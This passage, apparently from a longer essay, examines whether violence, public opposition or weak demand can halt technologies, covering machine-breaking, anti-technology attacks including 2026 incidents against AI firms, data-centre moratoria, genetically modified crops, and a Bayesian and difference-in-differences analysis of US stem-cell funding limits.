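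Farm workers destroyed nearly 400 threshing machines in southern and eastern England during the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on their old scale, and they judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Threshing machines spread widely again only around the 1850s, and by then many ran on steam.

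The longest delay that popular violence seems to have caused in these cases was about two decades. It depended on weak demand, because farm labour was cheap and the early machines saved farmers little money. Some farmers also disliked the machines and were glad to give them up. Textile manufacturers had much more to gain from their machines and replaced the ones the Luddites broke.

### Bombs and threats against researchers

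Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, sent or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) calls him the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. He argued that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were badly adapted to life in it.

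In 1993 Kaczynski's bombs seriously wounded the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter and the geneticist Charles Epstein. Both returned to work. The people he killed were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, not researchers. Computing improved rapidly throughout his campaign, which ended soon after the World Wide Web became popular. Bill Joy later wrote that he had felt he could easily have been the next target. Joy stayed in computing, though he found some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning when he came across it in a book by Kurzweil.

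In 2010, Swiss police arrested three people on their way to attack an IBM nanotechnology research centre under construction near Zurich. A court convicted them the following year. The centre opened in May 2011. IBM named it after Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, who had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which researchers now use for mechanosynthesis.

In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individuals Tending Toward the Wild claimed responsibility. The group admired Kaczynski. It feared that self-copying nanomachines would destroy life on Earth, a scenario that Joy had made famous. Neither victim was building such machines. Universities tightened security and some researchers became afraid to discuss their work, but nanotechnology research in Mexico continued to grow.

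Each of these attacks or plots was too brief to be a good test of whether violence deters researchers. Extremists who opposed animal experiments kept up the pressure for years, alongside a much larger lawful movement, and changed some decisions. In 2004 the University of Cambridge abandoned a planned centre for research on monkeys, partly because of the cost of security. The same year, builders withdrew from a new animal laboratory at Oxford after extremists threatened their company, and work stopped for 16 months. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist in Los Angeles, gave up experiments on monkeys after activists harassed his family.

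Even so, the number of animal experiments in Britain rose from about 2.9 million in 2005 to 3.7 million in 2010. Much of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice, so research on monkeys could have declined while the total grew. Intimidation can therefore stop a person or a building project, and perhaps discourage a narrow line of work, without stopping the wider field.

### Attacks connected with AI

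Until recently, AI had attracted little violence. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, published in September 2025 by the risk advisory company RANE, described only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on data centres and similar targets. It forecast that AI would very likely stoke extremism and lead to violence in the coming years.

Two months later OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that a man had threatened to harm its staff. According to WIRED, the company advised employees to take off their badges outside and not to wear clothes with its logo. The man had been associated with the protest group Stop AI, which disowned him and reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence.

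On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. Veilleux-Lepage (2026) reports in *Beyond Misuse* that a note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Gibson had helped decide where AI companies could build, though he was not an inventor or researcher.

Four days later, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The bomb set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. They also say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of their executives (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

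A complaint from the US Department of Justice (2026) charges Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under US law includes firebombs. In state court, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August.

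*Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), from the Soufan Center, an American institute that studies extremism, found a limited but notable number of online messages supporting Altman's attacker, though many fewer than after the killing of an American health insurance executive in 2024. The center's later brief, *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), found that explicit and credible threats were still a fraction of the online content opposing data centres. Even a small share of so many posts can be a serious problem for the people they threaten. In July, Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and had begun to lead to real incidents.

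None of this visibly slowed AI. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem five months after the attack on Altman's house. The company paused some of its training in August and September, but because of concerns about its safety practices and its models' behaviour, not threats to its staff.

### Whether the violence will grow

Forecasts of anti-AI violence depend on how closely a few incidents resemble the beginnings of earlier movements. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an October analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, compares the record of such violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. This comparison is a better guide than online anger, which is common even where attacks are rare.

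A short record, however, leaves much room for error. Suppose a country has two serious attacks in a year and that attacks happen independently. If the long-run average were one a year, the chance of two or more attacks in that year would be about one in four. If the average were four a year, the chance of two or fewer would be about the same. The true uncertainty is larger, because a well-publicised attack may inspire imitators. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that the two April cases do not establish a unified movement, and that courts still had to decide the allegations.

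Veilleux-Lepage explains why the number of attacks might rise. When an AI system harms someone, responsibility may be spread among the developer, the company that uses the system and a public agency, so the victim has nobody obvious to hold to account. AI also spreads faster than courts and regulators adapt. People who believe they have no legitimate way to complain are more likely to turn to violence. These causes are plausible, but the theory does not predict how often attacks will happen.

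Veilleux-Lepage, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), warns that as executives acquire bodyguards, the risk of violence may shift to researchers on open campuses and to local politicians. Widespread fear among researchers could interrupt laboratory work, whereas an executive's death might not.

### How violence backfires

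Violence tends to win sympathy for its victims. In 2006 a British teenager founded Pro-Test to defend the Oxford animal laboratory, and hundreds of people marched through the city in support. Scientists who had kept quiet about their experiments began to defend them in public. Parliament had already made it a crime to intimidate companies that dealt with animal laboratories, and courts later jailed several leading extremists. The Oxford laboratory opened in 2008.

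Police and AI companies have begun to respond to threats over AI as well. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) describes internal government documents, obtained by WIRED, showing that federal agencies are monitoring what they call "anti-tech extremism". Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reported that Anthropic was building its own system to monitor its opponents.

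Rich companies can easily afford guards. In 2024, Meta spent roughly $25 million on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his family, less than a thousandth of the roughly $44 billion it spent on research and development. A university department or small start-up has much less money for security, as the Cambridge case suggests. Security costs are therefore more likely to push research towards large companies than to stop it.

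Violence may do the most harm to peaceful critics of AI. Moreno-Gama had joined an online group that wants to pause AI until companies can show that it is safe. That group condemned the attack on Altman's house, as did many others that worry about AI, but they still have to explain that they have nothing to do with such attacks, which leaves less time for their arguments. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for companies and federal agencies to exchange more information about American citizens. If that surveillance discourages lawful campaigning, violence will have weakened the opposition to AI.

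Treating ordinary opponents of data centres as extremists could provoke more violence. The Counter Extremism Project warns that it would put peaceful campaigners under suspicion and make the few dangerous people harder to find. It would also support the extremists' claim that peaceful protest is useless. That claim has been wrong so far, since lawful opposition helped persuade New York to adopt a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, a far greater obstacle to the industry than any attack has been.

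### Why no attack has caused a lasting halt

None of these campaigns permanently stopped a technology. Of the two longest delays, the one in Soviet genetics ended when the government changed its policy, and the one in English threshing ended when the machines became worth more to farmers. In both cases, people elsewhere had preserved the knowledge, and killing a scientist does not erase what that scientist has already published or taught.

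AI is particularly hard to stop through violence. Thousands of researchers in several countries understand the main methods, and anyone can download many of the models. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so the loss of any one person matters less than it once did. Work on molecular assemblers depends on far fewer specialists, and a frightened young scientist can easily choose another branch of chemistry. Violence might delay assemblers by years, but the field's main results and designs are already published.

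A lasting halt would require attackers to keep people out of a field in every country that could pursue it. No small group has come close to doing this. States could do it only if all the leading powers took part, because any power that wanted the technology would protect its own scientists. If they all agreed, they could close the laboratories by law and would have little need to kill anyone.

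## Public opposition and lack of demand

Hostile opinion can stop a technology only if people act on it. Voters can press a council to refuse a permit, customers can avoid a product, and graduates can choose another career. People may also not want a technology enough to pay for it. The difference matters for a forecast because opponents have to keep winning to block a technology, while a product that nobody wants will go unmade even if no one opposes it.

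### How opinion becomes an obstacle

Large buildings are the easiest target for public opposition because they usually need permission from elected officials. A council can reject a single project or pass a moratorium on all of them. AI is vulnerable to such decisions because it runs in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers that use a lot of electricity.

Officials can also withdraw the tax breaks that American states used to offer to compete for data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that bills to create or increase such incentives had fallen from over 32 per cent of data-centre bills to 11 per cent. A developer who loses a tax break can still build, but at a higher cost. Even people with no say over a project may refuse a developer's money. Thompson and Richesin (2026), analysts at S&P Global, describe a volunteer fire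 department in Oklahoma that turned down $250,000 from Google because it feared losing public support.

Shops can abandon a product before most customers have refused it. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and they sold well. By 1999 newspapers were warning about "Frankenstein food", and both chains withdrew the purée.

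Workers who object can also change what their company does, but they could stop a whole field only if people with the same skills everywhere refused to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

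### Blackford's objection

According to Broderick, Russell Blackford argued that a technology can be possible and still go unused. His examples were crewed flight to Mars and video-conferencing, which nobody had banned and hardly anyone opposed.

In 2000, video-conferencing was a good example of a technology with little demand. AT&T had launched a video-telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970, but it cost $160 a month (more than $1,300 in today's money), and a set was useful only for calling somebody else who had one. At its peak the service had fewer than 500 sets. Later, computers and phones came with cameras, and fast internet connections made video calls almost free. When covid closed offices in 2020, people already had the equipment, and Zoom went from 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020.

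The lack of demand lasted only while the price was high and few other people could take the call. It delayed the technology by decades but did not stop it permanently.

Nobody has yet flown to Mars. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed sending a crew, but cost estimates ran to about $500 billion, and Congress would not pay. Technical difficulty may explain part of the delay, because nobody has shown that a crew could land, survive and return. The price has never collapsed as the price of a video call did, so there has been no comparable test of whether people would go if it were cheap.

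More than a billion people use AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. The largest American technology companies have set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Investors could lose money if future demand is too low. But Blackford's objection holds only if customers lose interest in better AI, and so far they have bought each improvement.

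The objection is harder to test for assemblers because none exist to buy. People would surely want cheap, atomically precise goods, but they have much less use for the intermediate steps, such as a machine that can place 18 carbon atoms at 4 K.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are the longest test of whether organised public hostility can hold back a profitable technology. Scientists add or alter genes in these crops, usually so that the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began growing them on a large scale in 1996. That year, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, and many Europeans stopped trusting official assurances about food.

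New GM crops needed approval at European level, and national governments had a vote. The European Union stopped approving them after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until there were rules on labelling the crops and tracing them through the food supply. People call this moratorium "de facto" because no law imposed it.

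In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) crops. A year later, after passing new labelling rules, the EU approved a type of GM maize for import. In 2006 the WTO panel found that the moratorium had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications the panel examined, and that six EU countries had banned approved crops without properly assessing the risks. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe to eat than other food.

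The complainants won the case, but few European farmers took up GM crops. A ruling can make a government process an application without creating demand for the seed or the food. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without showing a risk, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal.

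Genetically modified crops kept spreading outside Europe. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, estimated that farmers planted about 40 million hectares in 1999, 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019. The area doubled between 1999 and 2004, when European governments were most determined to resist the crops. Research moved too. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina because so many Europeans rejected the products.

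European opposition did affect which crops reached farmers abroad. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat, largely because farmers in the United States and Canada feared that foreign buyers would refuse their harvest. Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat for cultivation in 2020. Golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, has taken even longer. Scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced it in 2000, the Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked the approval in 2024. Campaigners caused only part of this delay, since the first version contained too little of the vitamin source to be much use.

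Soybeans, maize, cotton and oilseed rape cover nearly all the land under GM crops. Much of the harvest becomes animal feed, oil or cloth, so shoppers seldom see it sold as GM food. GM wheat and rice, which people eat directly, have been adopted far less. Regional opposition therefore limited the technology to fewer crops and delayed some of its most useful products, but the total area continued to grow. Even Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it genetically modified, because its livestock farmers depend on it.

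### The grey goo controversy

Opponents of GM crops soon began to oppose nanotechnology too. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used the name "grey goo" for a mass of self-copying machines that consumes the living world. Joy's essay brought the idea to a wider public in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. That spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the expression.

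The British government commissioned *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The report found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It focused more on nanoparticles, specks of ordinary material that might harm the lungs or the environment. It advised laboratories and factories to treat them as hazardous, and everyone to avoid releasing them as far as possible until more was known. It did not recommend a moratorium.

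About a month earlier, Drexler and Chris Phoenix had published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. They wrote that building such a machine would be difficult and pointless, so grey goo could hardly arise by accident. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

There was never much of a public movement around nanotechnology. In a poll of about 1,000 British people for the Royal Society's report, only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could give any definition of it. Of those who could, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent to make it worse.

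The controversy probably did more harm inside the profession. Chemists who made coatings and particles did not want the public to associate their work with the end of the world, and their simplest defence was to insist that assemblers were fantasy. Smalley ended his last letter to Drexler by accusing him and his followers of frightening children. A student who read the exchange would have learned that a Nobel laureate thought the subject impossible and irresponsible. Nobody has measured how many recruits this put off, but even a small number would have hurt the field because so few people worked on mechanosynthesis.

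### Polls on AI

AI is far better known than nanotechnology was, and less popular. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Another 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally.

Someone can be concerned about AI and still use it every day. Poll questions about policy require more of a choice. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 80 per cent said it should. In a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.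 The institute campaigns for such a ban, and probably few respondents had thought much about the subject before, so the figure is a weak guide to how they would vote.

*Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans in a March 2026 Gallup poll opposed building AI data centres in their local area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Opponents most often cited water and energy use, followed by quality of life, higher utility bills and pollution, especially noise. Someone enthusiastic about AI could share all of these objections, because they concern the local effects of data centres.

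### Moratoria on data centres

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the state's environmental department must pause certain permits for building or expanding data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, about as much power as 40,000 American homes. The pause lasts until another department finishes studying how data centres affect energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) gives the limit as one year, which would end in July 2027. The pause was still in effect in late September 2026.

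The order has large gaps. It exempts applications that the department had already declared complete, along with centres used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. It also doesn't restrict local permits, so a project that needs no state environmental permit can go ahead. A bill that the legislature passed in June would go much further, applying some rules to centres as small as one megawatt, but Hochul's office thought it needed more work.

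Nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centres were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May, but that figure probably overstates the loss from the state's moratorium, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. ABC11 also notes that the largest data centres had not been choosing New York. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the halted work at $10 billion, less than 2 per cent of what the largest technology companies planned to spend that year.

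New York mattered more as an example. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported fears in the industry that Democrats across the country would copy it. Three weeks later, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators elsewhere hesitant to do so. At least 14 states considered a moratorium in 2026, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a data centre, at a closed paper mill, that she expected to bring 100 permanent jobs. In Texas, a much more important state for the industry, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause in grid connections, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

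One bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, is aimed at AI itself. It would stop the construction of new data centres across the country until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* records an identical bill in the House of Representatives in June. President Trump, by contrast, wrote in August that communities that opposed data centres would "end up being backwards and poor".

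Local governments have gone furthest in restricting data centres. Hunter reports that by early November, researchers at the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoria in force in 45 states. These cover under 1 per cent of the country's counties, cities, towns and townships, although far fewer places have the land and power that a large data centre needs. Most moratoria last a year, and many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. Local governments had already extended at least 25 of the 126 in the researchers' database. Some are much longer, including one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031.

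On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against development. Montminy (2026) notes in *Data Centers on the Ballot* that all six measures decided earlier in the year also went against development, and that residents, not councils, had put most of the measures on the ballot. The results show strong feeling in the places that voted, but in most of those places people already cared enough to collect signatures. No state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio sought one on banning centres above 25 megawatts, but did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed.

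### Cancelled or moved

Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts the data center projects that local opposition disrupts. The table combines figures from its reports *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* with later ones from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
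| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Not compared here |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, so they overstate what the industry has lost. They are also hard to convert into computing capacity. An AI data centre costs very roughly $10 billion per gigawatt without its chips and $50 billion with them, so the $198 billion disrupted in the first half of 2026 represents anything from 4 to 20 gigawatts, depending on whether the announced values include chips. For comparison, Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported 43.4 gigawatts operating in the Americas, nearly all of it in the United States, and 25.3 under construction.

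Public opposition is only one reason AI data center projects run late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, and lists access to power and slow permits among the causes.

Some developers respond to local opposition by changing their design or looking for another site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a data centre that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, chose a cooling system that needs little water and carried on under county rules. In October Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another site in the region.

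Projects also seem to be moving abroad. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that proposals for sites above 100 megawatts kept up 2025's record pace in the first half of 2026. But North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80 to 64 per cent, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 per cent. If the total held steady, the power proposed in North America fell by a fifth. Opposition may explain some of this shift, but many governments also want AI computing in their own countries, and some of the proposed sites may never be built.

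Developers find it harder to move a data centre project elsewhere as more towns adopt restrictions in advance. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Other towns have imposed restrictions before any developer showed interest.

The growth of computing power limits how much public opposition can slow AI. If sales of computing power kept doubling about every nine months and opposition permanently kept a fifth of the new supply out of service, developers would reach any given total about three months late. If it kept out half, they would be about nine months late. To stall AI, opponents would have to stop the growth itself, which would take national laws in several countries.

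### Whether opposition will grow with AI

Many critics of AI expect resistance to grow as people see how it affects their electricity bills and jobs. The claim about bills has some basis. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington DC, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres, and households pay part of that.

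Only 8 per cent of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey reported by Fortune, so most opponents are reacting to what they have read, heard or expect. The figure does not show that neighbours mind less than anyone else, because the share of all Americans who live near a data centre may also be 8 per cent.

By some measures, opposition is growing more slowly. The Virginia researchers counted 73 new local moratoria in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then grew by only ten in the second. This may be because the communities most willing to act did so first.

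The counter-argument is that people who depend on AI will defend it. A ban would hurt people who use it every day at work and the employers who pay for it. This is a good reason to doubt that a democracy would shut AI down, but it offers little help to a developer who wants to build a data center in a particular town. Residents can refuse the data center and still use a model that runs in another state. Similarly, European farmers feed their animals GM soybeans that their own governments do not let them grow.

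Governments can address some of the complaints. New York's order directs regulators to consider making data centres pay in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool. The National reported that Yannick Veilleux-Lepage defended the New York pause, arguing that publishing environmental studies makes it clearer who is responsible for the effects.

Job losses would be harder to deal with, because moving a data centre to another state would not restore anyone's job. People who lost work to AI would have a reason to oppose it wherever it ran, and to ask for national limits on its use. AI had not greatly affected employment by late 2026, so nobody yet knows whether they would outnumber the people who rely on it.

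## What evidence would tell difficulty from suppression

Whether people are still trying to build a technology helps show why progress has slowed. If the technology is too hard to build, researchers spend as much as before, or more, but make less progress for the money wherever they work. If somebody is suppressing it, spending falls or moves elsewhere, and progress continues in places the restriction does not reach. If few people want it, spending is low even though no law or threat prevents the work.

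In Bloom and colleagues' equation, progress is effort times productivity. Difficulty lowers productivity, while suppression and lack of demand mainly lower effort. When researchers leave a field, those who remain may even get more done than before, because they duplicate less of one another's work. If half the researchers leave and progress falls by only 30 per cent, each remaining researcher achieves 40 per cent more.

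This calculation cannot separate suppression from lack of demand. To show suppression, an investigator also has to find a law, threat or campaign and evidence that it changed what people did.

### Signs of each cause

| Sign | Difficulty | Suppression | Lack of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Steady or rising until funders lose hope | Falls after a rule or threat, or moves elsewhere | Low from the start, or falls with sales |
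| Staffing | Many people work on the same few obstacles | People leave the restricted part of the field | Few people join |
| Results per unit of effort | Fall everywhere | Hold up wherever the work is legal and safe | Hold up among the few who try |
| Differences between countries | Small, after allowing for spending | Large, and they match the rules | They match incomes and prices |
| Migration of researchers | To other subjects | To other countries, in the same subject | To other subjects |
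| Secrecy | Ordinary trade secrets | Researchers hide the work itself | Little to hide |
| After a rule ends | Little changes | Work resumes, perhaps after a delay | Little changes |

Failed attempts are especially informative. In the notes for his talk at the Long Now Foundation, Vinge wrote that one symptom of AI proving too hard would be software failures so deep that no amount of money could disguise them. A ban produces few such failures because it prevents most attempts. Repeated expensive failures are therefore good evidence of difficulty, but the absence of a working machine is weak evidence if nobody has tried to build one.

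Vinge also expected simple, regular hardware such as data storage to be the last to stop improving. Difficulty should stop progress on the most complicated parts of a technology first, while a ban stops progress on whichever parts the law covers.

The most direct test is whether progress resumes after a restriction ends, though a recovery is easier to interpret than a continued stall. If researchers return quickly and succeed, the restriction was probably holding them back, as it was in Soviet genetics. If nothing happens, the technology may be too hard, but the specialists may also have retired, or investors may fear that the restriction will return. For example, few European farmers planted genetically modified crops after the European Union resumed approvals, but national bans and wary shoppers remained.

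### Combining the signs

Each of these signs can appear under more than one cause, so an investigator has to weigh several together. Bayes' theorem is the standard way to do this. The investigator starts with the probability of each cause before seeing any evidence, known as the prior. They multiply each prior by the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

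Suppose work on a technology stopped in one country at about the time the government banned it. Similar cases would suggest a 60 per cent chance that difficulty was responsible, and a 20 per cent chance each for suppression and lack of demand. An investigator then learns that the technology has kept advancing in countries without a ban, and later that spending on it in the first country began to fall two years before anyone proposed the law. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

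| | Difficulty | Suppression | Lack of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of progress abroad under this cause | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Probability after learning of the progress | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an early fall in spending under this cause | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Probability after learning both facts | 55% | 27% | 18% |

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of suppression against difficulty start at 20 to 60, or 1 to 3. Progress abroad is six times as likely under suppression as under difficulty, and multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 2 to 1. The early fall in spending is a quarter as likely under suppression as under difficulty, which brings the odds to 1 to 2.

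Multiplying these ratios is valid only if the signs are independent once the cause is known. Suppose the investigator, having reached odds of 2 to 1 from the progress abroad, learns that many specialists emigrated. On its own, emigration might also be six times as likely under suppression as under difficulty, and multiplying again would give 12 to 1. But specialists tend to move to wherever a field is doing well, and their arrival helps it do better. Once the investigator knows about the progress abroad, the emigration might be only 1.5 times as likely under suppression, which would make the odds 3 to 1. Falling budgets, closed laboratories and empty lecture courses may likewise all result from a single event.

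The result depends on the prior too. Someone who started out thinking suppression and difficulty equally likely would end with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of suppression from the same evidence. The calculation also assumes a single cause, but many stalls have more than one.

### The American limits on stem-cell funding

A US restriction on stem-cell research gives a rare chance to measure these signs. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. A cell line is a stock of cells that laboratories keep growing from one source. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from anything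 the federal government paid for.

The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the effect on Fred Gage, a biologist at the Salk Institute in California. He limited his work on the human cells because raising private money and equipping a separate laboratory took time and resources from his other research. The cells were no harder to grow in California than in Britain or Israel, so technical difficulty alone could not explain a gap that opened between American and foreign research after 2001.

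Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure that gap. They took 16 important articles on human embryonic stem cells from a government report of June 2001 and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for American and foreign authors. A fall in the American share would have proved little by itself, because other countries were catching up in many sciences. The researchers therefore made the same count for 51 early articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. As with human embryonic stem cells, American scientists had pioneered the method in 1998, but no special funding rule applied to it.

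This design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that, for every 100 foreign papers, the number of American ones fell from 100 to 90 in RNA interference and from 100 to 54 in stem cells. Without the restriction, American stem-cell papers would presumably have fallen to 90 as well. Since 54 is 60 per cent of 90, the restriction's estimated effect would be a 40 per cent loss of American stem-cell papers.

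On this measure, American stem-cell output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall then shrank to 29 per cent for 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The pattern within the United States also fits a restriction. Output fell by about 33 per cent on average at the 25 leading universities and by 46 per cent elsewhere, and after 2003 the leading universities recovered almost completely. They could raise private money more easily. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers with only American authors fell most, while the number written with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

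The timing points less clearly to suppression, because a rule announced in August can hardly have halved the year's output when, as Furman and colleagues estimate, papers take six months to a year to appear. They suggest that uncertainty had already discouraged scientists, since Bush's election ended hopes of generous funding and his administration froze grant applications. Fear of a rule can suppress research before the rule exists, but it is hard to tell when that fear began, and Furman and colleagues accept that something else may have caused part of the decline.

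The result also depends on the comparison field. When the researchers used other stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from embryonic cells to other kinds. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, so it does not explain the weaker result. A better explanation may be that the restriction also disrupted other work in laboratories that used both kinds of cell.

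Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the national total. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of these, the same as their share in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research.

The two studies measured different things. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, too few to measure an early decline precisely. The 16 articles in the earlier study each received about 32 citations per year, or roughly 500 a year in total. Most of the papers citing them in the first years therefore cannot have been experiments on these cells, and the large early loss was in the wider research that drew on the discovery.

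Both studies found that the work moved. According to Vakili and colleagues, publications rose quickly in states that began funding the research in 2005 and 2006, and declined in states that never did. American scientists also worked disproportionately with colleagues in permissive countries. Countries with restrictive laws or norms, such as Germany and Japan, produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28 per cent of those on other stem cells over the same years. These countries had capable biologists, so their restrictions are the most likely reason for the difference.

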